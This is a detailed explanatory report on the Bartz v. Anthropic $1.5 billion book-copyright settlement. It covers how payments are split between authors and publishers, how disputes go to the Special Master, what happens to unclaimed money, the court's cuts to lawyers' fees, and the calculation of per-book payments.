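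Some books have only one owner. If the contract ends and the rights revert, the author becomes the legal owner again. If a publisher commissioned a book as a work made for hire, the law treats the publisher as the author, and the person who wrote it has no claim.

The class excludes anyone who holds only the right to make derivative works of a book, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. For example, a studio that bought only the film rights to a novel gets none of the payment.

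### The split for each type of book

For trade and university press books, the plan has an optional default that splits the payment equally between the author side and the publisher side. If everyone who filed a claim for a book chooses the default, JND pays on that basis and nobody has to produce a contract. According to the notice, the default is an equal split because many publishing contracts already require author and publisher to share money recovered from infringers equally.

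Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reported that class counsel made the default split optional because nobody could have reviewed every contract. Class counsel also presented it, in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), as a response to Judge Alsup's comments on books with several claimants and on the need to respect individual contracts. Any claimant can reject the default split by ticking a box and sending in the contract or other evidence. A single rejection stops the default split, and JND then contacts the other owners.

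The default split saves work for both sides. But an author whose contract promises more than half has to know that, find the contract and send it in to get that share. A publisher that wanted more than half would have to do the same for every title, which could mean thousands of contracts for a large publisher.

Co-authors split the author half equally unless they specify otherwise. Co-publishers split the publisher half the same way, for example when one company has the hardback rights and another has the paperback rights.

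A sole owner gets 100 percent of the payment. Sole owners include self-published authors, authors whose rights have reverted, and publishers that bought all rights in a book without owing anyone royalties.

Educational works have no default split because, according to the notice, their contracts vary too much for one to make sense. The plan defines these as works from publishers that specialise in books for teaching students and professionals and sell them through educational and professional markets. Each claimant states in good faith what share the contract gives them. They can describe their reasons without attaching documents, or say that they do not know the share and upload the contract for JND to interpret.

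The Authors Guild found that educational publishers often take the whole copyright and that few of their contracts mention money recovered from infringers. When a contract doesn't mention it, many publishers have claimed that the royalty rate applies. If the author's royalty is 10 percent, the publisher claims 90 percent of the award.

A royalty rate is a poor guide to dividing this money. It is low partly because the publisher pays for editing, printing and distribution out of its share of sales, but Anthropic's payment involves no printing or distribution. The publishers' best counterargument is that they had already paid to develop the book that Anthropic copied. The notice covered contracts that set shares for other kinds of income but don't mention infringement, but its only instructions to owners were to fill in the form and ask for help if unsure.

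The label "educational" has caused disputes. In a comment on a Writer Beware article, a writer of many *For Dummies* guides said that Wiley was claiming 90 percent of the payment for those books, including titles long out of print. Wiley had replied that the guides were educational because they were instructive, and cited its "substantial editorial and production investment". The writer objected that ordinary bookshops sell the guides. The plan's definition supports both sides, because it depends first on what kind of publisher Wiley is and then on where such publishers' books are sold. On a $3,000 award, the label could cost the author $1,200 by reducing the author's share from 50 percent to 10.

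### Four ways to divide $3,000

The table uses a round $3,000 for each book, as the plan's own example does. That example is the second row.

| Book | Claims | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Novel in print with a trade publisher | Both choose the default | $1,500 to the novelist, $1,500 to the publisher |
| University press book by three co-authors | All four choose the default | $1,500 to the press, $500 to each author |
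| Textbook with a 10 percent royalty | Publisher claims 90 percent, author agrees | $2,700 to the publisher, $300 to the author |
| Mystery whose rights reverted in 2015 | Author claims 100 percent, former publisher claims 50 percent | Nothing until the dispute ends, then $3,000 to the author if she can show that the rights reverted |

The claims on the mystery add up to 150 percent of its $3,000 payment, or $4,500. JND therefore holds back the whole payment, including the half that the publisher does not dispute.

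The reversion date matters because compensation for an infringement normally belongs to whoever owned the right at the time. The Authors Guild uses 10 August 2022, the download date in the settlement, as the cutoff. It says that an author whose rights reverted before then should get the full payment, depending on the contract, but that the publisher may have a valid claim to half if they reverted later. The author of the mystery should therefore get $3,000, but if her rights had reverted in 2024, she might get only $1,500.

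The plan lists authors whose rights "have reverted from the publisher" as sole owners, but neither the plan nor the notice gives the date by which the rights must have reverted. An author whose rights reverted in 2023 could read both documents and reasonably claim 100 percent. Writer Beware complained that the explanation should have come at the start of the claims process instead of in September 2026.

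Publishers can also challenge the Guild's date. If the rights to a LibGen book reverted in January 2022, the author would get the whole payment under the Guild's rule. But the publisher can argue that it owned the publishing right when Anthropic copied the book in June 2021. Hachette's window for its own claims, July 2021 to August 2022, seems to include such a book.

Other authors discovered that their rights had never reverted. Contracts often let an author reclaim the rights to an out-of-print book, but only on request. Writer Beware told one author, who had never requested the rights to some old technical books, that the publisher still held them. The Guild suggested that authors who had received no royalty statements for some time might still succeed in claiming 100 percent, and it asked publishers to withdraw their claims on books with no sales in over ten years. But if the contract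 requires a request, authors who never made one mostly depend on the publisher's goodwill.

### How a dispute reaches the Special Master

In early September 2026, JND sent claimants notices with a number and a PIN for an online portal. One version said that all claimants agreed on the shares, and the other said that at least one book had an "allocation difference". In the portal, claimants could confirm the shares shown, enter a different percentage, or upload evidence such as a contract or a reversion letter.

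Claimants first had 30 days to settle a dispute between themselves. On 17 September, after many complaints about mistaken claims, the Guild reported that they now had 60. Several large publishers set up email addresses for these disputes. If the two sides still disagree after 60 days, JND tries to broker an agreement, and if that fails, the dispute goes to the Special Master, Theodore Cheng. The disputed money stays in an interest-bearing account.

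Alsup appointed Cheng on 25 November 2025. In July, the US District Court for the Northern District of California stated that Cheng's decisions are "final and binding without a right of appeal". The notice had already told claimants that his decisions would be final and that by filing they accepted that he might decide their case. Scrivener's Error (2026), a blog that followed the case, incorrectly described his role as making recommendations to the judge.

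The standard he applies to disputes changed slightly before the order was final. Class counsel's March *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* called for "a reasonable determination based on the evidence", while the judge's final version requires him to resolve disputes "based on the law". The change should help any claimant with a clear contract, because it leaves less room for a compromise between the two sides' claims.

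All documents sent to Cheng, including publishing contracts, stay confidential, which protects both sides' business terms. But hundreds of textbook authors may have nearly identical contracts with the same publisher, and if Cheng's rulings also stay private, one author's win will not help the others. In early November, Writer Beware was still complaining that nobody had explained how the proceedings would work.

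Only people who filed a claim can use this procedure. If an author did not file, JND calculates that author's share from the publisher's form, and the author cannot challenge the split even if the form is wrong.

### What the September notices revealed

Many authors found in the portal that their publisher had claimed too much of the payment. Writer Beware collected their reports and sorted most of them into two groups. In the first, publishers had claimed 50 or 100 percent of the payment for books whose rights had reverted. In the second, they had claimed 100 percent for books still in print, where the author expected half.

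The first list grew to 28 publishers and imprints, including parts of Penguin Random House, HarperCollins, Hachette, Macmillan and Simon & Schuster. The second had 23, six of them university presses. One author reported wrong claims on 16 reverted books and another on 11. These lists show that the problem was widespread among publishers, but not how many books it affected, since authors with complaints are the most likely to write to a watchdog. Some of the claims may have been valid, because a publisher can own the copyright outright or have lost its rights only after August 2022. Writer Beware guessed that the problem was big but admitted it could see only a small part of it.

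The errors look more like carelessness than an attempt to take authors' money. Steven Zacharius, the head of Kensington Publishing, blamed a misunderstanding about how to fill out the bulk claim form and promised authors their 50 percent. George Sandison of Titan Books said his company had tried to remove reverted titles from its bulk claim and asked for help finding any it had missed. By 8 September, authors were reporting that HarperCollins had corrected its claims on reverted Harlequin books.

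Correcting a mistaken 100 percent claim on a book in print was fairly easy, because JND could change a publisher's selection for many books at once. Books whose rights had reverted to the author were harder, because someone had to check each title, and an author whose publisher did not act had to find a reversion letter that might be decades old. The Guild advised authors who had neither the letter nor a record of asking for one to upload a signed statement that they believed the rights had reverted. One dead author's child wrote that the estate's files had no reversion letters for two books that HarperCollins was claiming.

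If a publisher wrongly claimed 100 percent and the author never filed, the notices showed no conflict and there was nobody to object. Publishers will have fixed some of these claims when they corrected their forms in bulk. The rest could leave authors with nothing, which is worse than a delay. This could affect many books, because only about one form was filed for every four people JND reached.

Literary agencies also appeared on the forms. Writer Beware listed 14 at first, after authors reported claims of 15 to 25 percent. Several agencies then said they had never filed. Michael Bourret of Dystel, Goderich & Bourret wrote that his agency was "rather shocked" to see its name. Another agent suspected that publishers had copied the agency's name from the contract clause that says where to send the author's money. This would explain many of the cases, though the Guild reported that some agents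 had filed. Whether an author owes the agent a commission depends on their agreement.

Some authors found that a stranger had claimed all of their books. Contributors to anthologies disagreed with editors and publishers over how to divide one payment among many stories. A British author whose book had separate UK and US publishers found that each expected half, which seemed to leave nothing for her. She later worked out that under the default split, the two publishers would share one half.

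A finance company offered to buy authors' claims for up to $1,500 per book. That was roughly what the settlement would pay an author on the default split within months, and about half of what it would pay a sole owner.

### Confusing messages and the November deadline

The notices caused some of the confusion, because a notice of no disagreement did not always mean that the shares were right. Writer Beware's blogger opened a page headed "No Disagreements" and found claims that she had not known about and disputed. The Guild told authors in this position to contact JND at once, because the payment for a book that appeared undisputed would be divided as shown.

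Authors entered the right percentages in the portal, received a confirmation and later found the old figures back on the screen. In November, Writer Beware passed on an explanation from the newsletter Publishers Lunch that staff had to review every correction by hand before it appeared. Until then, many authors had been entering the same correction repeatedly. Authors outside the United States also struggled with a form field for an American tax number. JND told them to upload a foreign tax form through a separate page, which one author found only by searching old emails.

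On 13 November, JND updated the portal to show every change it had received by 2 November and listed the books it planned to pay for first. In its *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the Authors Guild urged writers to check their claims before the 20 November deadline. Objecting to a wrong split delayed payment, as did any change made after 2 November, even to correct an obvious mistake.

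The first payment, due in the week of 23 November, was $2,203.56 per book, or $1,101.78 for an author on the default split. The Guild expected JND to pay in December for books held up by simple errors or disputes between publishers. If an author and a publisher actually disagree, the payment has to wait for an agreement or a ruling.

A publisher can usually wait longer for the money than an author can. An author who is owed $3,000 for a reverted book might accept $1,500 now to avoid months of argument. Interest on the disputed money does little to offset this pressure to settle.

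### The objection to paying publishers

Law professor Lea Bishop, whose objections the judge later struck, did not oppose the $1.5 billion settlement itself but wanted authors to receive all of the money. In her *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Bishop, 2026), filed on 3 April 2026, she argued that authors had brought the case and that copyright law and book contracts entitled them to 100 percent of the award. She said publishers had joined late and then, with help from class counsel, designed a plan that favoured themselves. She asked the court to give authors independent lawyers and to let her submit a fuller argument on whether publishers should receive anything.

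Bishop's legal claim is weak for an ordinary book in print. A publisher with an exclusive licence legally owns the publishing right and could have sued Anthropic on its own. The Guild reports that most trade contracts have a clause on dividing money from infringers, which contradicts the idea that contracts generally give authors everything. Bishop would not accept the Guild as a neutral source, since she accused it of helping to make the deal. But the plan already gives 100 percent to authors who are sole owners, and authors with unusually good contracts can reject the default split.

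She had more evidence for her complaint about how the plan came about. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* reported that Alsup had criticised class counsel for bringing in an "army" of lawyers, including some from the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers. Bishop quoted his worry that they were working out a deal to force "down the throat of authors". In a December 2025 order on fees, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) recounted that class counsel had tried again to install "Publishers' Coordination Counsel", law firms to help with the settlement on the publishers' behalf.

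However, the same proposal included coordination counsel for authors. The three class representatives were all writers, and the judge found in July that they had "participated heavily" in negotiating the settlement, including the plan of allocation. Publishers also had authors' addresses, which was a practical reason to involve them, and thirteen, including Penguin Random House and Pearson, had agreed to supply contact details. Publishers clearly influenced the plan, but this evidence does not show that they wrote it alone. The equal split also matches a common contract term, so authors could plausibly have reached the same result with separate lawyers. The treatment of textbooks is more open to suspicion because it left each author to argue with a publisher that could claim 90 percent.

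Bishop also said that Alsup had uncovered a secret fee-sharing arrangement between class counsel and the publishers' lawyers, and had recommended an independent investigation before his successor approved anything. She accused class counsel of hiding this from the new judge. In July, Martínez-Olguín cited Alsup's December order in refusing to pay any fees to lawyers whom the court had not appointed. But she relied on his more favourable October opinion in finding no sign of collusion, and she did not mention an investigation or directly answer Bishop's most serious accusation.

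Bishop also argued that authors would have to fight their own publishers alone. Class counsel would no longer represent them, the publisher would have a lawyer, and no judge would hear the case. She proved partly right in the autumn. Authors did have to defend their shares, and those with reverted or educational books had the hardest time. But many publishers gave up mistaken claims once they knew about them, and the Guild offered to represent its members before Cheng. Authors who are not members have to pay for a lawyer or go without one, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the $1,500 or so in dispute.

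Other observers shared some of her unease. Authors Alliance agreed that publishers were likely to benefit substantially from a case that authors had brought, and Writer Beware called publishers the "big winners". Bishop estimated that publishers would take half of the money or more. They would get half if every book followed the default split. Reverted and self-published books lower their share, and textbooks and works made for hire raise it.

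Class counsel did not address Bishop's main point in their March draft order. They wrote that she and another objector, Ruden, had complained that the dispute process did not include authors' agents and had feared that Cheng would favour publishers. They dismissed both concerns in one sentence. Bishop told the court in April that this misrepresented her, because she had objected to the presumption that publishers should share the money at all.

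The judge nevertheless repeated counsel's description almost word for word in July. She responded that she had carefully reviewed Cheng's credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest. She addressed the larger question indirectly, by confirming a class definition that includes legal owners, and therefore publishers, and by striking Bishop's objections for lack of standing.

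## What happens to money nobody claims

Settlement money can go unclaimed because nobody files for a book, or because a publisher files and the author does not. JND may also be unable to find an owner, or may send a cheque that the owner never cashes. Some money may also be left in the account at the end.

| Situation | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Nobody filed for the book | The claimed books share the whole fund |
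| One owner filed, and a known co-owner did not | JND sends the co-owner a share anyway |
| JND cannot find one of the owners | JND holds the share, which probably goes to the owner who filed if nobody appears |
| An owner who did not file never cashes the payment | The owner who filed gets it, 18 months after final approval |
| An owner who filed never cashes the payment | Probably to everyone who did cash theirs |
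| A balance remains at the end | Class members again, or a related cause if the sum is too small to divide |

### Why Anthropic gets nothing back

The settlement fund is non-reversionary, so none of it returns to Anthropic, however few people claim. In some other class actions, the defendant promises a fixed sum to each person who files and keeps whatever is left.

Suppose a company settles a case over ten books for up to $30,000, or $3,000 a book, and owners claim six of them. If the company pays only for claimed books, it pays $18,000 and keeps $12,000. If the fund is non-reversionary, the company pays the full $30,000, and the owners receive $5,000 for each of the six books before fees.

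A defendant that pays only on claims saves money when turnout is low, so it has a reason to want a difficult form and a short deadline. Anthropic had no such reason because it owed money for the full list of works, whether or not they were claimed. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 2 September, gave the final number of claimed works as 449,731. If Anthropic had owed $3,000 for each of those works and nothing for the others, it would have paid about $98 million less.

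Money could have gone back to Anthropic only if the settlement had collapsed. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* allowed either side to cancel if the court refused approval or a higher court overturned it. Anthropic could also cancel if owners opted out more than a certain number of books, a number left blank in the public copy. Judge Alsup pointed out in his October 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the class would also have regained its legal claims if the settlement had collapsed.

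The settlement is now very unlikely to be overturned on appeal. According to Class Counsel, no class member or objector appealed in time, and the two pending appeals come from law firms that the judge left out of the fee award. Both sides agree that the settlement has taken effect.

### Books that nobody claimed

The *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* divides the net fund among claimed books only, so JND sets nothing aside for the rest. Unclaimed books drop out of the calculation, but the money stays in the fund. The Authors Guild wrote in April that unclaimed works "are taken out of the settlement fund", which could give the impression that some money leaves with them.

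Owners of these books, which number about 30,900 in the final count excluding opt-outs, get no payment and can no longer sue Anthropic over the past copying. The release also covers claims they did not know they had, because the agreement waives a California rule that normally protects unknown claims. The one benefit they share with everyone else in the settlement is that Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies.

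Silent owners of listed books get no money and can no longer sue, which leaves them worse off than owners of unlisted books, who also get no money but can still sue. In effect, claimants receive the money paid for the silent owners' rights. This is hard on an author who never heard of the case, but Anthropic would probably not have paid $1.5 billion if every silent owner could still sue. Letting Anthropic keep the silent owners' share would not have helped them.

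Some of these owners probably never heard from JND. The settlement would bind them whether or not they received a letter or email, according to the class notice from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. For about 2,350 of the listed books, JND had no notice it could count as delivered, including 86 books for which it had no address for anyone connected with them. Even if all of those books went unclaimed, more than 28,000 other unclaimed books had at least one potential owner whose notice did not bounce. Some of those people may have ignored the notice, and others may have had no rights in the book.

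### Claims that arrived late

As the agreement required, JND gave people who had filed incomplete forms by the deadline another 28 days, until 27 April, to complete them. This may explain part of the rise in claimed books from 440,490 in mid-April to 449,731 in the final count.

An owner who missed the deadline needs the court's permission to file a claim. Class Counsel reported in September that a small number of class members had asked since the May hearing to file late, and promised to send their requests to the judge within two weeks. No ruling on them appears to be public.

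The September report estimated the first payment at $2,203.56 per book, subject to changes for interest and late claims. The estimate was unchanged in November, which suggests that JND had not added any late-claimed books by then, though extra interest could have offset the effect of a very small number.

There is a good case for accepting these owners' late claims. The judge refused most late opt-outs because the owners had no good excuse, and in one case also because a late withdrawal would undermine the settlement's finality. A late claim does not undermine finality for Anthropic, which pays the same total either way. Each extra book would reduce the first payment on every other book by about half a cent. JND needs a fixed count before it can send money, but it could pay a few latecomers from Anthropic's last instalment.

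### Owners who did not file for a claimed book

Once JND receives a claim for a book, it has to write to every other known owner, including anyone named on the form. Those owners have 70 days from the date of the letter to file their own claim, even if the general deadline has passed.

Donald Passman got one of these letters, dated 29 April 2026. Under the plan, he had until at least 8 July to file a claim, so he could probably still have filed one when he made his late request to opt out on 30 June. The judge refused that request.

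If the co-owner still does not file, JND pays them the share shown on the form it has. If the publisher chose the default split, a novelist who ignores every letter gets the same $1,101.78 from the first payment as the publisher, and loses only the chance to argue for more.

That loss can be serious if the publisher's form is wrong. In the draft notice, class counsel wrote that anyone who failed to file on time would be bound by the shares set during the claims period. In *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master*, Alsup (2025) removed that sentence because it left out the second chance to file and might push people to claim when they would rather opt out. He offered blunter wording, under which a silent owner would receive "only the allocations if any" that the claims process had made in that person's favour.

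Alsup also wanted the notice to state that payment amounts and recipients' names would be public records, with only banking and personal contact details blacked out. An author who never filed should therefore be able to find out who was paid for her book, though it may be too late by then to change the split.

The rule for co-authors is less clear. The notice divides the authors' half equally among "all authors who file a valid claim", unless they specify otherwise. If three scholars wrote a university press book with a $3,000 award and one of them never files, a literal reading gives the other two $750 each and the third nothing. But the same notice provides for a cheque to owners of shared books who don't file, which would mean $500 for each author. The second reading fits the plan better. It also fits Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Allocation and Payment Summary Portal*, where the default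 divides half the payment among "all authors".

The largest share of unclaimed money probably belongs to co-owners who did not respond. Claims up to April suggest that authors had filed for at most about 314,000 books, leaving about 126,000 that only publishers had claimed. If each of those publishers owed its author half, the first instalment alone would include almost $139 million for authors who had not filed. The true amount is uncertain because some authors will have responded within their 70 days, and some publishers own all the rights or owe the author only a small royalty share.

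### Owners whom JND cannot find

An owner who files a claim sometimes does not know who else has rights in the book, or knows only a name. If the percentages on the form add up to less than 100, JND pays the owners it knows about. It pays the remainder once it has identified the missing owner, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

Under the notice's harsher terms, an owner whom JND cannot reach, or who does not respond after reasonable efforts, loses the money but is still bound by the release. Other claimants may then get that owner's share.

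The documents can be reconciled if JND first holds the money and the owner forfeits it later. None of them sets a separate deadline for missing owners, but under the plan, an owner who did not file has 18 months from final approval to cash a cheque "or otherwise claim these funds". That wording seems to include people who never got a cheque, so their deadline is probably 20 January 2028 as well.

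The rule can also help authors. Suppose a small press closed in 2023 and the rights in a novel went back to its author. Because the press still held the publishing right when Anthropic downloaded the book, it may be owed half the award. If the novelist files and nobody collects the press's half, she should eventually get both halves.

### Cheques that nobody cashes

The Authors Guild told writers that JND might reallocate unclaimed cheques after 18 months. This comes from the plan's rule for owners who did not file. If such an owner has not cashed the cheque within 60 days, JND must try other ways to contact them, look for a better address and send at least one more cheque. If the owner still has not taken the money 18 months after final approval, the money goes to the owner who filed for the same book.

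The timetable has changed since class counsel wrote it. The Independent Publishers Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Detailed Timeline Post Preliminary Approval* assumed final approval on 23 April 2026. Under that schedule, JND would have sent the last round of cheques on 9 October 2027 and given away any uncashed money two weeks later, so an author who was travelling could have lost the last instalment.

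Final approval came three months later than that, and Anthropic's flotation has brought its last payment forward, so silent owners should now have much longer to cash the last cheque. The plan was to send the extra cheque about 120 days after final approval. That would be 17 November 2026, before JND was due to send even the first payments, so JND will have to send the extra cheque later.

Owners who filed claims have less time under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement*, which makes a cheque void after 90 days. A cheque issued in the week of 23 November would become void in late February 2027. If an electronic payment fails, JND must try to contact the owner within 30 days, and the owner has 90 days in total to collect the money. After that, the money stays in the fund for the class members who collected their payments.

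This seems backwards, because a person who filled in the form can lose the money almost a year before a person who ignored it. JND may well replace an expired cheque if the claimant asks promptly, but the agreement does not require it to.

It is also unclear who gets a claimant's uncashed share of a jointly owned book. The agreement sends it to everyone, but Alsup wrote in October 2025 that uncashed money would go first to the same book's other owners and only later to other books. He was explaining how the plan protects people who do not file, so the agreement's rule probably still applies to those who do.

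Sending a silent owner's share to the co-owner keeps the total for each book equal, which was the basis of the plan. But it gives publishers a reason to hope that their authors stay silent. A publisher with 100 books on the default split would gain about $110,000 from the first instalment if none of the authors cashed their cheques. The main safeguard is that JND, not the publisher, has to look for the authors, and it has sources of addresses besides publishers.

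### The balance at the end

Some money will probably remain after JND has paid everyone it can. It could come from uncashed cheques or from the $18.22 million the judge let counsel hold back for future costs. JND estimated its own costs at about $15 million, so most of that reserve may be spent.

The agreement requires JND to divide what is left among class members in proportion to their earlier payments, unless doing so would cost more than the money is worth. If $1,101.78 went uncollected for each of 1,000 books, about $1.1 million would be left, or $2.45 for each claimed book. That might be worth sending to a publisher with thousands of books, but probably not to an author with one.

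If postage is the problem, JND can make the final payment only to people who accept electronic transfers. Authors who asked for paper cheques could then miss the last few dollars.

The money goes to cy pres only if another round of payments is not feasible. Cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", here means giving leftover money to a cause related to the class's interests. The plaintiffs would propose a recipient, and both Anthropic and the judge would have to approve it, though Anthropic could not refuse unreasonably. The agreement's stated aim is to avoid cy pres altogether.

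No recipient appears to have been chosen for any final balance. The agreement and the plan do not name one, and the July order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California only repeats that any such balance would need court approval. A recipient may never be needed, and the size of the balance will probably not be known before 2028.

### Books that an owner opted out

An opted-out book also gets no payment, but its owners keep the right to sue. According to Writer Beware, about a third of the writers who opted out have since been represented in lawsuits. Anthropic still pays the full $1.5 billion, so the money that would have gone to opted-out books goes to the claimed ones.

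One owner's opt-out removed the whole book from the settlement, so a publisher could lose its payment even after filing a claim, and one of a textbook's three co-authors could withdraw it for the other two as well. The other owners also lost the right to object to the settlement, because it no longer affected them.

Anyone who opted a book out of the settlement had to name any other owners, and JND had to notify them. These co-owners could ask that person to reconsider before the March deadline, but they could not bring the book back into the settlement themselves. The person who opted out was banned from asking co-owners for anything in return. Without that ban, an owner could have opted out simply to make co-owners pay for the book's return. The notice warned that the court would hear of any such demand.

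The rule probably treats each book as a unit because copyright law awards statutory damages per work, not per owner. If a publisher could take the settlement money while the author sued separately, Anthropic might pay twice for the same book. Still, the rule was hard on a co-owner who wanted a guaranteed payment of a thousand dollars or more but was left with the right to bring an expensive lawsuit.

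## How turnout sets the payment for each book

JND, the settlement administrator, finds the payment for one book by division:

payment per book = (fund + interest − deductions) ÷ claimed works

The fund is $1.5 billion before deductions for the lawyers' fees and expenses, a reserve for administrative costs, and service awards, which pay the three named plaintiffs for their work on the case. When the two sides filed their *Joint Case Management Report* (2026) in January, only the size of the fund was certain. They told the court that the payment for each book would depend on interest, costs, fees and the number of claimants.

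### From $4,877 to $2,932 in four weeks

In March 2026, class counsel asked for $187.5 million in fees, about $2.8 million in expenses, a reserve of $18.22 million and $150,000 in service awards. The Authors Guild calculated the total as $208,649,950.26, which left about $1.291 billion for rights holders before interest. Dividing that by the 264,809 books claimed at the time gives $4,876.53 per book. By 16 April, claims covered 440,490 books, and dividing the same amount by that number gives $2,931.62 per book.

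The expected payment had fallen by 40 percent in four weeks. Forecasts of a bigger payout had circulated after the March filing, and the Guild had to tell writers that those forecasts would not come true. The forecasts were never sound, because rights holders still had eleven days to file claims and counsel had said that some of the largest had not yet filed.

If rights holders had claimed every book on the list, each book would have earned $2,676.60. The 41,970 unclaimed books added about $255 to the payment for each claimed book, or $128 for an author on the default split. About $10 of the $255 came from the 1,802 books that owners had opted out, assuming none of those also counted as claimed.

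A change in turnout affects the payment for each book much more when turnout is low. The Guild says the typical claims rate in a class action is around 10 percent, and at that rate the same money would have paid about $26,800 per book. When turnout is near 91 percent, another percentage point, or about 4,800 books, lowers the payment by about $32 per book.

Bloomsbury, a large publisher, has 14,087 titles on the settlement's list, according to a post that Writer Beware reproduced in July. If all of them were among the books claimed by April, its claims lowered the payment for every other book by about $97.

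### What the court let the lawyers take

*Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026), by the law firm Bricker Graydon, recounts that the notice to class members allowed for fees of up to 25 percent of the fund, or $375 million. Class counsel first requested 20 percent, or $300 million, and planned to give a quarter of that to other firms that had helped with the settlement. According to Writer Beware, Judge Alsup was "extremely blunt" in opposing the request, especially the money for the other firms. On 19 March, after he had left the bench, counsel reduced the request to 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million.

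His successor, Judge Martínez-Olguín, cut it again in July, to $101,561,111. Federal courts in California usually start from 25 percent of the fund but can depart from that when a very large fund would give the lawyers a windfall. She instead used the lodestar method, which multiplies the lawyers' hours by their hourly rates and then adjusts the result for risk, quality and the benefit to the class.

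According to the July order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, class counsel had worked about 22,490 hours by 1 December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027. At rates between $550 and $2,250 an hour, those hours came to $27,082,963. Counsel requested $187.5 million, or 6.92 times that amount, which the judge found far too high for a case of this size. She allowed 3.75 times the amount, which is about $2,950 an hour and 6.8 percent of the fund.

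The judge said the multiplier already rewarded counsel for settling quickly, in response to the usual objection that paying lawyers by the hour rewards slow work. The case settled about a year after the writers sued. She also said a percentage fee would still be a windfall, even though counsel had worked efficiently and found evidence that enlarged the class. Counsel still did well by the standards she cited, since multipliers in the region generally run from 1 to 4. Another judge had awarded 20 percent of a $1.976 billion settlement for college athletes, but by class counsel's account the multiplier there was only 3.3 or 3.4.

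More than a third of counsel's hours were projected, so the judge ordered 10 percent of the fee, about $10.2 million, held back until the parties file their final accounting. If counsel's time turns out to be worth less than projected, she can cut the fee by up to that amount. Cutting the full amount would add only about $23 to the payment for each book.

The other deductions were much smaller:

- **Expenses:** The judge allowed $2,635,197.46. She refused another $340,000 that lawyers without a court appointment had paid into the litigation fund.
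- **Reserve:** She approved the full $18.22 million, which covers JND's bills and the Special Master's. Counsel must itemise the costs and get her permission before they spend any of it.
- **Service awards:** She cut these from $50,000 to $15,000 for each of the three plaintiffs, because nobody had shown that they risked retaliation. The cut saved about 23 cents per book.

Together, the deductions fell from $208.6 million to $122.5 million. The table shows the payment per book under both totals, before interest.

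| Works claimed | Deductions requested in March | Deductions awarded in July |
|---|---|---|
| 264,809 (19 March) | $4,876.53 | $5,202.01 |
| 440,490 (16 April) | $2,931.62 | $3,127.29 |
| 449,731 (final count) | $2,871.38 | $3,063.03 |
| 482,460 (the whole list) | $2,676.60 | $2,855.24 |

At the final count, the judge's cuts raised the payment for each claimed book by about $192, nearly all of it from lower lawyers' fees. The 9,241 books added to the count after 16 April offset $64 of that increase. Unclaimed books, including opt-outs, added about $208 to the payment for each claimed book, slightly less than the $226 per claimed book that goes to lawyers' fees.

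### The appeal over fees

Three of the firms that received nothing have appealed. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* names as coordination counsel for publishers, filed one appeal together. Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, which had the same role for authors, filed the other.

The appeals concern only fees, so they do not stop JND from paying rights holders, but they could reduce the last payment. If the firms won the whole $75 million that class counsel first meant to share with other lawyers, and the money came out of the fund, each book would lose about $167. A loss that large is unlikely because the judge awarded only about a third of the original $300 million. The same one-quarter share of her award would be about $25 million, or $56 per book. A court could also take the money from class counsel's fee, which would cost rights holders nothing.

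Class Counsel told the judge in September that Anthropic's last $450 million would be "more than sufficient" for any reserve the appeals required. That is true, but a reserve would delay some of the money for authors and publishers.

Stacy Werner, one of the objectors, tried to join the appeals. She mailed her request on 25 August, six days after the deadline, and class counsel said the judge could deny it without further argument.

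### Why the first payment was $2,203.56

Rights holders are paid in installments because Anthropic is funding the settlement that way. By 19 August 2026 the company had paid $1.05 billion plus interest, but the last $450 million might not have arrived until September 2027. Class counsel chose to distribute the money already paid rather than wait for the rest.

The table follows their September calculation for the first payment and uses the same method for the last one. Both columns divide the money by 449,731 claimed works.

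| | First payment | Last payment |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the account | $1,083,000,000 | $450,000,000 plus interest |
| Lawyers' fees | $71,092,778 | $30,468,333 |
| Expenses | $2,635,197 | none |
| Reserve | $18,220,000 | none |
| Service awards | $45,000 | none |
| Left for rights holders | $991,007,025 | $419,531,667 plus interest |
| Per book | $2,203.56 | $932.85 plus interest |

The fees in the first column include the 10 percent that the judge is holding back, so class counsel were to receive about $64 million from the first distribution.

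The account was expected to hold $33 million more than Anthropic's three instalments because of interest. Some of this came from Anthropic, which owed interest on the third instalment from the date of preliminary approval. The account earned the rest from its investments, which may include only bank deposits, Treasury bills and other investments backed by the US government. Any tax on those earnings comes out of the fund.

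The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website is slightly misleading when it describes the first payment as about 70 percent of the total award for each book, which would make the total about $3,148. In class counsel's calculation, 70 percent is the share of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had paid by then. All the expenses, service awards and reserve also came out of the first payment, while only the remaining fees have to come out of the last one.

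The two payments in the table add up to $3,136.41 per book. That is $73 more than the $3,063.03 in the earlier table, all of it from interest in the first payment. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), a September post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gave a similar unofficial estimate of about $930 for the second payment and a little over $3,000 in all.

Interest on the last $450 million will raise the total further. It has accrued since 25 September 2025 at the three-month Treasury bill rate, which changes every month. At an average of 3.5 percent a year, it would come to about $20 million by mid-December 2026, or $44 per book. That would bring the total per book to about $3,180, or $1,590 for an author on the default split.

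Alsup had described the award as about $3,000 "less costs and fees", so most claimants should end up with slightly more than he led them to expect, but only because some books went unclaimed. If every listed book had been claimed, the total per book would have fallen to about $2,965, on the same assumption about interest.

The total could still change a little. If JND's costs match its estimate, about $3 million of the reserve would be left, or about $7 per book. If JND rejects every claim on a book, that book is no longer counted in the division, and the payment for each remaining book rises by a fraction of a cent.

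### What the stock market listing changed

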